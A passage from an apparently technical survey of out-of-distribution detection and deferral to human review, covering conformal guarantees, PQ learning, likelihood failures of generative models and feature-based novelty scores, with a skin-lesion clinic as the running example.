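The density of foreign inputs is unknown, as in Li and colleagues' ratio, so Narasimhan and colleagues either replace the density ratio with an existing OOD score or estimate it from a mixture of familiar and foreign examples. With ImageNet as the familiar data and no foreign examples in training, one version clearly improved on earlier methods for five of eight foreign collections. For photographs of faces, its average combined risk was 0.145, compared with 0.178 for the best earlier method and 0.241 for softmax confidence. For objects close to ImageNet's classes, it did worse than softmax confidence (0.378 against 0.325). A second version, which used a different OOD score in the same formula, did worse than softmax confidence on all eight collections, so the optimal formula helps little when the estimate of familiarity is poor.

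The joint rule also leaves out the reviewer's errors. They could be restored by returning to the original comparison. If an input has a chance $\pi(x)$ of belonging to an unknown class, where the classifier is certain to be wrong, and $e_{\text{in}}(x)$ is the classifier's chance of error on known classes, deferral pays when

$$
\pi(x)+(1-\pi(x))\,e_{\text{in}}(x)>e_m(x)+c
$$

With $\pi(x)=0.15$, $e_{\text{in}}(x)=0.05$ and $c=0.05$, the reviewer must err on fewer than about 14% of such cases for deferral to be worthwhile. Familiarity affects this comparison through $\pi(x)$, but the reviewer's error rate must also include errors on unknown diseases, and past records may contain no decisions on those.

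## The case for guarantees that rest on stated assumptions

A deferral rule learned from past records has no guarantee on cases unlike those records. Supporters of formal guarantees want the operator to know in advance which error rate has a proven limit, and what must be true of the data for the limit to hold. A calibration set is enough to limit false alarms, but limiting the classifier's errors on a new distribution requires more, such as an assumption about the form of the correct rule.

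### A limit on false alarms

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn any familiarity score $s$ into a p-value by ranking the new case among $n$ calibration cases:

$$
p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i : s(X_i)\le s(x)\}}{n+1}
$$

Suppose a clinic has 999 calibration cases and defers whenever $p\le 0.05$. If 30 calibration cases score no higher than the new one, $p$ is 0.031 and the case goes to review. If 80 do, $p$ is 0.081 and the classifier decides.

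The proof assumes that an ordinary new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 cases, including the new one, is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. Under it, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, and the clinic defers the case only if its score is among the lowest 50. The false alarm rate is therefore 5%, or lower if some scores are tied.

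The limit holds for any score whose developer did not use the calibration cases to build it. It holds for the Mahalanobis score even when the features are not normally distributed, and for a score drawn at random, which would detect nothing.

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator matters when the calibration set is small. Without this correction, if the clinic flags every case beyond the 95th percentile of its calibration scores, the false alarm rate is 5.05% with 2,000 calibration cases but 9.5% with 20.

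The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a clinic might have drawn. A clinic has only one, and its own rate may be higher. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result that this rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down and $\alpha$ is the target rate. For a 5% target this gives:

| Calibration cases | Range containing 95% of clinics' false alarm rates |
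|---|---|
| 99 | 1.7% to 10.0% |
| 999 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 9,999 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

A clinic with 999 calibration cases that wants to be 90% sure its own false-alarm rate is at most 5% can set its threshold at the 41st lowest calibration score instead of the 50th. Bates and colleagues also derive adjusted p-values that give this assurance for all thresholds at once. With 1,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, so the detector flags fewer cases, including fewer foreign ones.

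Even with a low false alarm rate, most of the cases sent to review can be ordinary. If 100 of 10,000 cases are foreign, a 5% rate sends 495 ordinary cases to review, and they make up 83% of the deferred cases even if the detector catches every foreign one. Bates and colleagues show that a standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, can limit this share to a target $\alpha$. The operator collects a batch of $m$ cases, sorts their p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and sends the $k$ cases with the smallest p-values to review. With a 10% target and p-values of 0.004, 0.03, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.8, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the first three cases go to review.

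Because all the p-values use the same calibration set, an unlucky set shifts them together. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid despite this, but Fisher's combination test, which pools p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers, does not. With a very large calibration set and a batch three times its size, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

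### Why the miss rate has no general limit

Limiting false alarms does not limit misses. If a new disease produces scores distributed like those of the training classes, about 95% of its cases will pass a detector with a 5% false alarm rate. Li and colleagues' example of dogs and cats came close to this. The miss rate could even reach 100%, for example if foreign images with plain backgrounds all fell near the middle of a training class.

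A better score can't always help. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For a training distribution $P$, a new distribution $Q$ and any detector with false alarm rate $\alpha$,

$$
\text{miss rate}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)
$$

If the distance is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 5%, every possible detector misses at least 85% of the cases from $Q$. A large distance makes a good detector possible but doesn't ensure that the clinic has one. Documenting the training set more fully, as regulators may ask, would not supply the missing information, which is about the foreign cases.

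Fang, Li and colleagues studied when a detector can be learned from familiar data in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the lowest risk its class of rules can reach as the training set grows, and does so for every pair of familiar and foreign distributions under consideration. If no pair is ruled out, detection isn't learnable for any non-trivial class of rules.

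One reason guarantees need stated assumptions is that the distributions of familiar and foreign inputs can overlap. When they do, no single rule can accept every familiar input and reject every foreign one. The best compromise depends on how common foreign inputs will be, which can't be learned from the training data.

Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for many classes of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks and non-overlapping distributions, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A detector can then succeed by accepting only inputs it has already seen, but a clinic cannot collect every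 possible photograph of a mole.

Fang and colleagues find that, with a finite number of familiar distributions, detection is learnable if and only if one rule can be nearly optimal for both the familiar inputs and every unfamiliar distribution paired with them. They conclude that we should not expect any detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and foreign inputs isn't enough for a guarantee, but show that a minimum distance $\tau$ between them is. The detector accepts an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of some training input. No foreign input can be that close, so the detector catches every foreign input, and its false alarm rate falls as the training set grows.

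This is the nearest-neighbour score with $k=1$, but its threshold comes from an assumption about foreign inputs instead of a calibration set. The operator has to know $\tau$, which might be reasonable for faces sent to a skin-lesion classifier, but not for an unknown disease that resembles a known one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind.

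### Abstaining where consistent rules disagree

Another approach ignores distance and asks whether the training data settle the answer. Suppose the correct rule is a threshold on a line, so that every input at or above some unknown value is positive. The training inputs lie between 0 and 8, with negatives up to 3 and positives from 5. Any threshold above 3 and up to 5 fits these data. The system decides a case only if all the fitting thresholds give it the same label:

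| Input | Distance to nearest training input | Nearest-neighbour detector with cutoff 1 | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.1 | Classifier decides | Defer |
| 4.6 | 0.4 | Classifier decides | Defer |
| 100 | 92 | Defer | Positive |

The input 100 is far from all the data, yet every threshold that fits the data makes it positive. The input 3.1 is very close to a known negative, but it would be positive with a threshold of 3.05 and negative with a threshold of 4.

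The system makes no errors on the cases it decides, because the correct rule is one of those that agreed. This holds under any covariate shift, since it does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. The guarantee does not limit the share of cases the system defers. With 1,000 training cases, about 0.2% of cases from the training distribution would typically fall in the gap, but a new clinic might send only inputs between 3 and 5.

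The guarantee depends completely on the correct rule being among those considered, and there are several ways for that to fail:

- Label noise can exclude the correct rule. Suppose the correct threshold is 4, but someone recorded a negative case at 3.2 as positive. The fitting thresholds now lie between 3 and 3.2, and the system wrongly labels 3.5 positive.
- Under concept shift, the training data fit a rule that no longer applies. If the threshold moves from 4 to 6, the system gets 5.5 wrong.
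- The developer may have chosen the wrong class of rules. If inputs are positive only between 4 and 50, the system is wrong about 100. Had the developer allowed for intervals as well as thresholds, the system would have deferred 100, since an interval could end anywhere above 8.

Semantic shift also breaks the guarantee, because all the rules can agree on a wrong label. An operator could add a familiarity check to catch such inputs, but it would defer 100 as well as 3.1.

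Theorists have studied agreement between classifiers for decades. According to *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), Rivest and Sloan asked in 1988 for classifiers that make no errors and rarely abstain. Two years later, Kivinen showed that this can require exponentially many examples, even when the rule is a simple rectangle and the distribution does not change. Large neural networks pose a related problem because they are so flexible that some network fitting the training data would probably disagree with the others about almost any new image, and the system would defer nearly everything.

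### Conservative classifiers

Jessica Taylor's conservative classifiers are an early proposal for a system that asks a human about questions unlike its training data. Her example system predicts people's moral judgments after training only on ordinary moral problems. She assumes that using the classifier has an average loss of at most 1 on training inputs, that asking a human always has a loss of $k$, and that the system has access to the density of inputs in training and can predict it for the next case. She does not assume a class of rules.

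Nobody knows which inputs the classifier handles badly, so Taylor plans for the worst. An average of 1 on the training distribution allows the classifier to be perfect everywhere except on one input $x$, where it costs $1/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. If the system uses the classifier on $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$, the expected cost is $\pi(x)\,p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. Keeping this below a limit $d$ for every input gives

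$$
\pi(x)=\min\left\{1,\ d\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\right\}
$$

The system then chooses $d$ to minimise the worst-case total cost. Suppose strange questions make up 1% of the training data but 20% of new cases, and asking a human costs 10. With the best $d$, about 0.81, the system uses the classifier on every ordinary question and 4% of the strange ones, and its expected cost is at most 2.7. Always asking a human would cost 10, and always using the classifier could cost 20.

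The input 100 would go to a human, because without a class of rules the training data give no information about it. Taylor also points out that if inputs carry a timestamp, every new case differs from all the training cases, so the system would almost always ask a human. A developer must therefore decide which differences matter before comparing densities. The limit also assumes that the cost of using the classifier on a given input stays the same, which concept shift would violate.

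### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues assume a class of rules but replace the two known densities with samples. In their model, called PQ learning, $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ is the new one. The learner receives labelled cases from $P$ and unlabelled cases from $Q$. It returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that $h$ may decide. If $f$ is the correct rule, then with high probability two rates must be small:

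$$
\mathrm{err}_Q=\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\ne f(x)\ \text{and}\ x\in S],\qquad
\mathrm{rej}_P=\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S]
$$

The system must make few errors on new cases, drawn from a distribution $Q$, and reject few cases like the old ones, drawn from $P$. Goldwasser and colleagues don't limit rejections on $Q$ directly, because if $Q$ has nothing in common with $P$, the system may have to reject nearly everything. The rejection rate on $Q$ is at most the rate on $P$, written $\mathrm{rej}_P$, plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. If $\mathrm{rej}_P$ is 5% and the distance is 0.3, at most 35% of new cases go to review.

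The error rate $\mathrm{err}_Q$ is a share of all new cases, including deferred ones, so it can be much lower than selective risk, the error rate among the cases the system decides. If $\mathrm{err}_Q$ is 2% and the system decides a tenth of the new cases, it may be wrong on a fifth of those. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) addresses both selective risk and coverage. Its procedure either certifies a deferral policy or refuses to. It assumes that the labelling rule is unchanged and that there is a known limit on how much more common any input is under $Q$ than under $P$. No such limit holds when the new cases include inputs that never occur in training.

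PQ learning needs unlabelled new cases because some shifts are visible only in a group. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 lung scans, which might each look normal but would be suspicious as a cluster. The correct label for these scans is "abnormal", a class the system already has, so the new disease does not break the assumption about rules.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, does not reject every input on which the fitting rules disagree. It rejects a region only if enough new cases fall there to matter:

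1. Train a classifier $h$ that fits the labelled training data.
2. Among all rules in the class, find the rule $c$ with the highest score. The score is the share of new cases, not yet rejected, on which $c$ and $h$ differ, minus $\Lambda$ times the share of training cases on which they differ. With $n$ training and $n$ new cases, $\Lambda$ is $n+1$, so one disagreement on a training case outweighs any number on new cases.
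3. If the score is above a tolerance $\varepsilon$, reject every input on which $c$ and $h$ differ and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and let $h$ decide all the inputs that remain.

In the threshold example, suppose $h$ has a threshold of 4 and $\varepsilon$ is 5%. Of 100 new cases, 3 lie between 3 and 4, 23 lie between 4 and 5, and the rest are outside the gap. A threshold of 5 also fits the training data but differs from $h$ on 23 new cases, so the algorithm rejects the inputs between 4 and 5. On the remaining cases, the threshold that fits the training data and differs most from $h$ is just above 3. It differs on only 3 cases, which is within the 5% limit, so the algorithm stops with 23 cases deferred and a risk of at most 3 errors on the rest.

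The input 3.1 would now get a negative label, although the agreement rule defers it. If a new clinic sent 40 cases close to 3.1, the algorithm would reject that region too.

The correct rule $f$ is in the class and agrees with $h$ on every training case, so it is always one of the rivals. If $h$ misclassified accepted inputs that made up more than 5% of the new cases, $f$ would score above 5% and the algorithm could not have stopped, so the error limit holds. Rejections on $P$ stay low because the algorithm never rejects a training case, and fresh cases from the same distribution mostly behave like the training cases.

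Goldwasser and colleagues trained a variant on handwritten lower-case letters, then tested it on a set that also included capitals. It kept high accuracy, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals. Because uneven rejections can themselves do harm, they warn against using the method where the proper remedy is a more diverse training set, as with commercial classifiers that are much less accurate on dark-skinned faces.

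### The cost in data and computation

For a class with VC dimension $d$, $n$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled cases, and a failure probability $\delta$, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

$$
\mathrm{err}_Q\le 2\varepsilon^*,\quad \mathrm{rej}_P\le\varepsilon^*,\qquad
\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}
$$

Thresholds on a line have $d=1$. With $\delta=5\%$ and 1,000 cases of each kind, the error limit is 59%, too high to be useful. With 100,000 of each, the error limit is 6.3% and the rejection limit is 3.2%. A linear rule over 512 features has $d=513$ and would need about 29 million cases of each kind for an error limit of 10%. Actual errors may be far lower than these worst-case limits. But Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes of rules, no algorithm can reduce errors and rejections faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving them takes four times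 as much data.

Label noise further weakens the possible guarantees. If the best rule in the class errs on a share $\eta$ of cases, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. When $\eta$ is 1%, that limit is on the order of 10%.

Step 2 of the algorithm is also hard to compute. Goldwasser and colleagues turn it into an ordinary training problem by building an artificial data set with $\Lambda$ copies of each training case, labeled as $h$ labels it, and one copy of each remaining new case, given the opposite of $h$'s label. The rule with the fewest errors on these data is the rival used in step 2. For 1,000 training cases, the data set has about a million entries. With a 5% tolerance, the algorithm can run for up to 20 rounds. Finding the rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard even for some very simple classes, so no known method does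 it efficiently in every case.

### Later work on PQ learning

Kalai and Kanade (2021) reduced this burden in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, separates the inputs that $h$ labels positive from those it labels negative. Within each group, it trains further classifiers to tell new inputs from training inputs while flagging almost none of the training inputs, and it rejects whatever they flag. This resembles a familiarity detector, but it learns from examples of the new inputs, which ordinary detectors don't have. Slice-and-Dice needs only a learner that tolerates noise in one direction, and Kalai and Kanade proved that no weaker kind of learner is enough. They also proved that an efficient algorithm for rules as simple as "all of these features are present" would solve a famous learning problem that was still open in May 2026.

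Researchers have since found efficient algorithms by assuming more about the training inputs. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) gave the first algorithms whose running time does not grow prohibitively with the number of features. These algorithms cover linear rules, for example, when the training inputs follow a normal distribution and the new inputs follow any distribution. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) added more such algorithms and, for some classes of rules, cut the running time from exponential to polynomial in the number of features.

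Chandrasekaran and colleagues also allow for noisy labels and some concept shift. Take the rule in the class with the lowest combined error on the old and new distributions, and call its two error rates $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$. If $e$ is the lowest training error of any rule in the class, and the system may reject a share $\eta$ of cases from the training distribution, then

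$$
\mathrm{err}_Q\le\lambda_{\text{test}}+\frac{\lambda_{\text{train}}+e}{\eta}+\varepsilon
$$

With $\eta=5\%$, $\lambda_{\text{test}}=1\%$ and both training errors at 0.1%, the limit is 5% plus $\varepsilon$. If both training errors are 1% instead, the limit is 41% plus $\varepsilon$. Concept shift can raise $\lambda_{\text{test}}$, and the operator can't measure $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ without new labels.

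Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that rejecting a whole batch is computationally as hard as picking out individual cases when nothing is known about the training distribution. In drift detection, by contrast, judging a whole batch is easier than judging individual cases. A learner that rejects a batch must be able to distinguish it from the training data, if only slightly for any single input. Their method combines many of these weak signals to divide the inputs into regions, and rejects regions that contain almost exclusively new cases. They also showed that linear rules can be learned efficiently if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels before it sees any new cases.

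In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) apply the idea to sequences of decisions. Their system imitates an expert and stops as soon as one of a small set of policies, all consistent with the expert's recorded actions, would act differently. In their example, a car trained on dry roads could pull over in a blizzard instead of attempting a normal turn.

Practical versions for neural networks give up part of the guarantee. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) lists three obstacles to using Rejectron: it handles only two classes, its artificial data set grows with the square of the training set, and it has no protection against overfitting. Their method, Detectron, trains networks to agree with the original classifier on the training data and disagree with it on new cases. It gives each new case a small weight, 1/11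 for a batch of ten, instead of copying each training case many times.

Detectron reports a harmful shift if its networks can disagree with the classifier on many more of the new cases than on a fresh batch of familiar ones. It outperformed earlier tests on images and tabular data, particularly with as few as ten new cases. But it tests the batch as a whole, so it can't identify which cases to defer.

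## Whether distance and density measure familiarity

Even a random score can have the correct false alarm rate, so a correct rate is not evidence that a score measures resemblance to the training data. Researchers test whether it does by separately scoring inputs that clearly come from a different source than the training data.

### House numbers that score above the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a generative model, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. They compared the likelihood it gave to new CIFAR-10 photographs with the likelihood it gave to images of house numbers. They also trained a model on pictures of clothing and compared its likelihoods for new clothing pictures and handwritten digits. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where a lower figure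 means a higher likelihood.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | House numbers: 2.39 |
| Clothing | 2.96 | Handwritten digits: 1.83 |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images the higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites a later test in which Glow's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.064. This means that when a house number was paired with a CIFAR-10 photograph, the house number got the higher likelihood about 94% of the time. A system that deferred the least likely 5% of images would send almost none of the house numbers to human review.

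Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, it also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to the kind of images it was trained on. The effect ran in one direction only, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. The effect persisted throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it.

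### High density where there are no samples

One proposed explanation is that the densest part of a distribution can contain almost no samples. Take a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, where each coordinate varies independently with mean 0 and variance 1. Its log-density depends only on the squared distance from the origin:

$$
\log p(x)=-500\log(2\pi)-\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2
$$

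The density of a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is highest at the origin. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so it has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 45. About 95% of samples have a squared distance between 914 and 1,090, and fewer than one in $10^{20}$ have one below 625. The density at the origin is about $10^{217}$ times the density at a typical sample, but the region around the origin has so little volume that samples practically never fall there.

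A density detector with a 5% false alarm rate would defer inputs with a squared distance above 1,075 but accept the origin and rate it the most familiar input possible. The Mahalanobis score would do the same, since the origin is the mean. Inputs with unusually little variation would also be rated more familiar than typical ones. If every coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the squared distance would be near 250 and the log-density about 375 higher than usual. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap in likelihood for a simplified version of Glow partly to such differences in the variance of the data.

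*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes accepting inputs only if their likelihood is close to the average for the distribution. This test would reject the origin in the example. However, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) point out in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that the test cannot detect unfamiliar images whose likelihoods match those of familiar ones. They also class it as a test for batches, not single images.

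The first problem is that any score that reduces an input to one number can miss some unfamiliar inputs. The point $(31.6, 0, \dots, 0)$ has a squared distance of about 1,000, so it passes both the density test and the typicality test, although its first coordinate is 31.6 standard deviations from the mean. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that, under a mild condition, every such score does no better than guessing on some foreign distributions, even if the developer knows the training distribution exactly.

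### Image statistics, estimation error and coordinates

Kirichenko and colleagues studied the cause in normalizing flows, the class of models that includes Glow. A flow uses a series of reversible steps to convert an image into numbers that follow a normal distribution. Each step keeps some of the pixels and uses them to predict the others, and accurate predictions raise the image's likelihood. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture, so a flow can predict pixels well whatever object the picture shows. A flow trained on images of clothing accurately predicted the pixels of handwritten digits.

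Developers can train a flow to tell two image sets apart, but ordinary training rewards only high likelihood on the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues improved detection by restricting how much information the flow's prediction networks could pass on. Training the flow on high-level features instead of pixels also helped, though this brings back the risk, described by Li and colleagues, that the features omit what makes an input unfamiliar.

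Zhang and colleagues argue that models of CIFAR-10 give house numbers high likelihoods because of estimation error. Nobody would expect a house number in a sample from the CIFAR-10 distribution, however large, so they reason that its true likelihood is zero. They reject the typicality explanation because it requires house numbers to lie within the CIFAR-10 distribution, in which case no detector could separate the two perfectly.

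The error can be small. Suppose a model was otherwise perfect but assigned 1% of its probability to house numbers. This would add about 0.015 bits to the more than 10,000 needed to encode each CIFAR-10 image, a difference that ordinary measures of fit would hardly detect. House numbers would score about 2.06 bits per dimension, roughly what they score under a model trained on them. CIFAR-10 photographs would score 3.46, so house numbers would appear far more likely. This account is compatible with that of Kirichenko and colleagues, whose work helps explain why the errors favour simple, smooth pictures.

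Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that removing the error would not be enough, because density depends on how one records the data. If $f$ is a reversible change of units, then

$$
p_{f(X)}(f(x))=\frac{p_X(x)}{\lvert f'(x)\rvert}
$$

Suppose skin lesions have a relative diameter $x$ between 0 and 1, with density $2x$. A clinic could record $x$, its square or its fourth power, and all three contain the same information:

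| Recorded value | Density of a lesion with $x=0.1$ | Density of a lesion with $x=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x^4$ | 50 | 0.62 |

A density detector would rank the small lesion as more unusual than the large one in the first row, and the reverse in the last. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, any distribution has a change of coordinates that makes its density uniform, as in the middle row. In those coordinates, neither density nor typicality can single out any input.

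This argument does not refute Zhang and colleagues, because a density of zero remains zero in any coordinates. The choice of coordinates also cannot explain every case of the paradox. PixelCNN, one of the models that Nalisnick and colleagues tested, assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, and relabelling those values does not change their probabilities. Estimation error is therefore the more convincing explanation for the house-number images. The choice of coordinates matters more for rare but genuine patients, whose true density is low but not zero.

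Some repairs adjust the likelihood for how simple the image is, measured by how well it compresses. Others divide it by the likelihood from a second model of image backgrounds. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several more and objects that they all rely on one or a few summary numbers. Zhang and colleagues' proof implies that each repair must miss some unfamiliar inputs.

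### Tables and patient records

The paradox is much rarer in tables. Kim and colleagues trained flows on 47 tabular data sets and compared them with 13 other anomaly detectors. The flows had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the next best method. Kim and colleagues say the paradox is rarer in tables because most of these tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and because the columns are less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels.

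However, Kim and colleagues define the paradox strictly. A large share of the other detectors must outperform the flow, and every one that does must do so by a clear margin, so a single narrow win rules out a data set. On a table of yeast data, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5 and seven detectors did better, but the case did not count because one of them was ahead by only 0.0002. They also chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on these same tables, which a hospital without examples of anomalies could not do.

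Studies of patient records are less encouraging. In 2020, Ulmer and colleagues tested many uncertainty estimates on tables of medical data, using clinically realistic groups of unfamiliar patients, and almost none of the methods gave convincing results. Azizmalayeri and colleagues later used intensive-care records to compare density models with detectors added to already trained classifiers. Detection worked well for patients very different from the training population, but remained an open problem for those only somewhat different. Many of the added detectors did poorly alone but improved considerably when combined with a distance measure. Distance thus seems useful for patient records, but least reliable for unfamiliar patients who closely resemble familiar ones.

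### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that successful detectors of unfamiliar images respond to the absence of known features rather than the presence of new ones. They mainly study one score, the classifier's largest raw class value before softmax. Each class's raw value is a weighted sum of features, many of which are active when a particular pattern appears in the image. A new kind of object activates fewer of the features that the known classes rely on, so the largest raw value falls.

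Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and showed it all ten. Images from the known classes pushed about 10 features above a chosen level of activity, compared with about 6 for the new classes. In a second experiment, they tested whether the missing features belonged to the object or to its background. They trained a network to recognize eight kinds of object, such as birds and trains, then blurred the object in each picture, left the background sharp, and recorded which features changed.

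For the new-object image with the lowest score, the absence of features that normally count in favour of a known class lowered the score's raw value by 6.23. Features that count against the class, and become more active when the object is missing, lowered it by another 1.11. The remaining object features together accounted for 0.18. Across all 857 pictures of new objects, the absence of features that favour a known class explained almost all the variation in the score.

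The hypothesis also predicts that the largest raw value should beat the Mahalanobis distance, because it uses only the features relevant to each class. The AUROC figures agree:

| Images | Known / new classes | Largest raw class value | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 0.883 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 10 | 0.757 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette (a small part of ImageNet) | 6 / 4 | 0.814 | 0.454 |
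| ImageNet, easier new classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder new classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.515 |

This comparison is weaker evidence than the blurring experiment, because the Mahalanobis distance has other known weaknesses and does much better with large pretrained networks.

If missing features drive the score, hiding a familiar object should cause false alarms. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540. A plaster over part of an ordinary mole could similarly send the image to review. A picture with both a familiar and an unfamiliar object might not be sent to review when it should be, because the familiar object keeps the score high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating each object and then scoring it separately.

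In the CIFAR-100 experiment, adding 80 other classes to the training set raised the AUROC of the largest raw value from 0.757 to 0.886, but the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.588. New objects still activated fewer features than known ones, so the broader training improved the measurement of familiarity but did not make it detect novelty.

### Scores that look for unexpected features

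Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, explain the blind spot by the weights in the classifier's final layer. Training gives each class small weights for features that matter mainly to other classes. An unfamiliar input may activate those features strongly, but the small weights suppress the evidence. Their score therefore compares the input with the average training case of the predicted class $m$, using the features both before and after weighting:

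$$
C(x)=\bigl[f(x),\;f(x)\odot w_m\bigr],\qquad
s(x)=\lambda(x)\cdot\frac{1+\cos\bigl(C(x),\bar C_m\bigr)}{2}
$$

Here $w_m$ holds the weights of class $m$, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, $\bar C_m$ is the class average, and $\lambda(x)$ is the largest raw class value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights are $(1, 0.5, 0)$ and a typical familiar input has features $(3,1,0)$. An unfamiliar input with features $(3,1,4)$ gets the same raw value, 3.5, because the third weight is zero. But the cosine is 1 for the familiar input and about 0.74 for the unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar input's final score is 13% lower.

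Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the score on five networks with ImageNet as the familiar data. They set thresholds using one collection of foreign images and measured accuracy on familiar and foreign images together. With NINCO, a collection chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet's classes, the score's accuracy was 69.3% on ResNet-50, an older network. Softmax confidence achieved 67.5% and the previous best method 62.3%. On the newer Hiera network, the score's accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 75.8% for the previous best.

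On a related measure, ResNet-50 scored 0.365 on NINCO with only the weighted features, 0.681 with only the unweighted ones and 0.699 with the full method, which combines both. Hiera scored 0.807, 0.809 and 0.812. The unweighted features therefore contain useful evidence, but combining them with the weighted ones adds little on some modern networks. The method cannot use a pattern that the network never learned to represent.

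Sivaprasad and Fritz (*Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, 2023) address that limit by looking at the input itself. They use a type of network that reduces to a single linear map for any given image, and this map shows what the network responded to. Their novelty score is one minus the cosine between the map and the image, so it rises when the network leaves more of the image unexplained. They add this score to the distance from the two nearest training cases.

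The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.953 across eight image benchmarks, compared with 0.938 for the best earlier method. For defects in manufactured goods, its AUROC was 0.893, above the earlier method's 0.864 but far below the 0.991 of a detector built to find local flaws. An operator who knew that defects were the main risk would do better with that detector.

### Which layer to measure

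Where to measure the novelty score depends on the kind of anomaly. Sivaprasad and Fritz measured it at the pixels for small defects, in a middle layer for objects very different from the training images, and near the end of the network for similar-looking classes. An operator who does not know which kind of anomaly to expect cannot be sure which layer to use.

The Mahalanobis distance also depends on which layer of the network it is measured in. Early layers respond to edges and textures, while later ones respond to patterns that separate the classes. Anthony and Kamnitsas showed in 2023 that no single layer is best for medical images. When they added artificial marks to scans, the best layer changed with the type of mark. They confirmed the finding on chest X-rays, using pacemakers as the unfamiliar feature for a network trained on patients without them.

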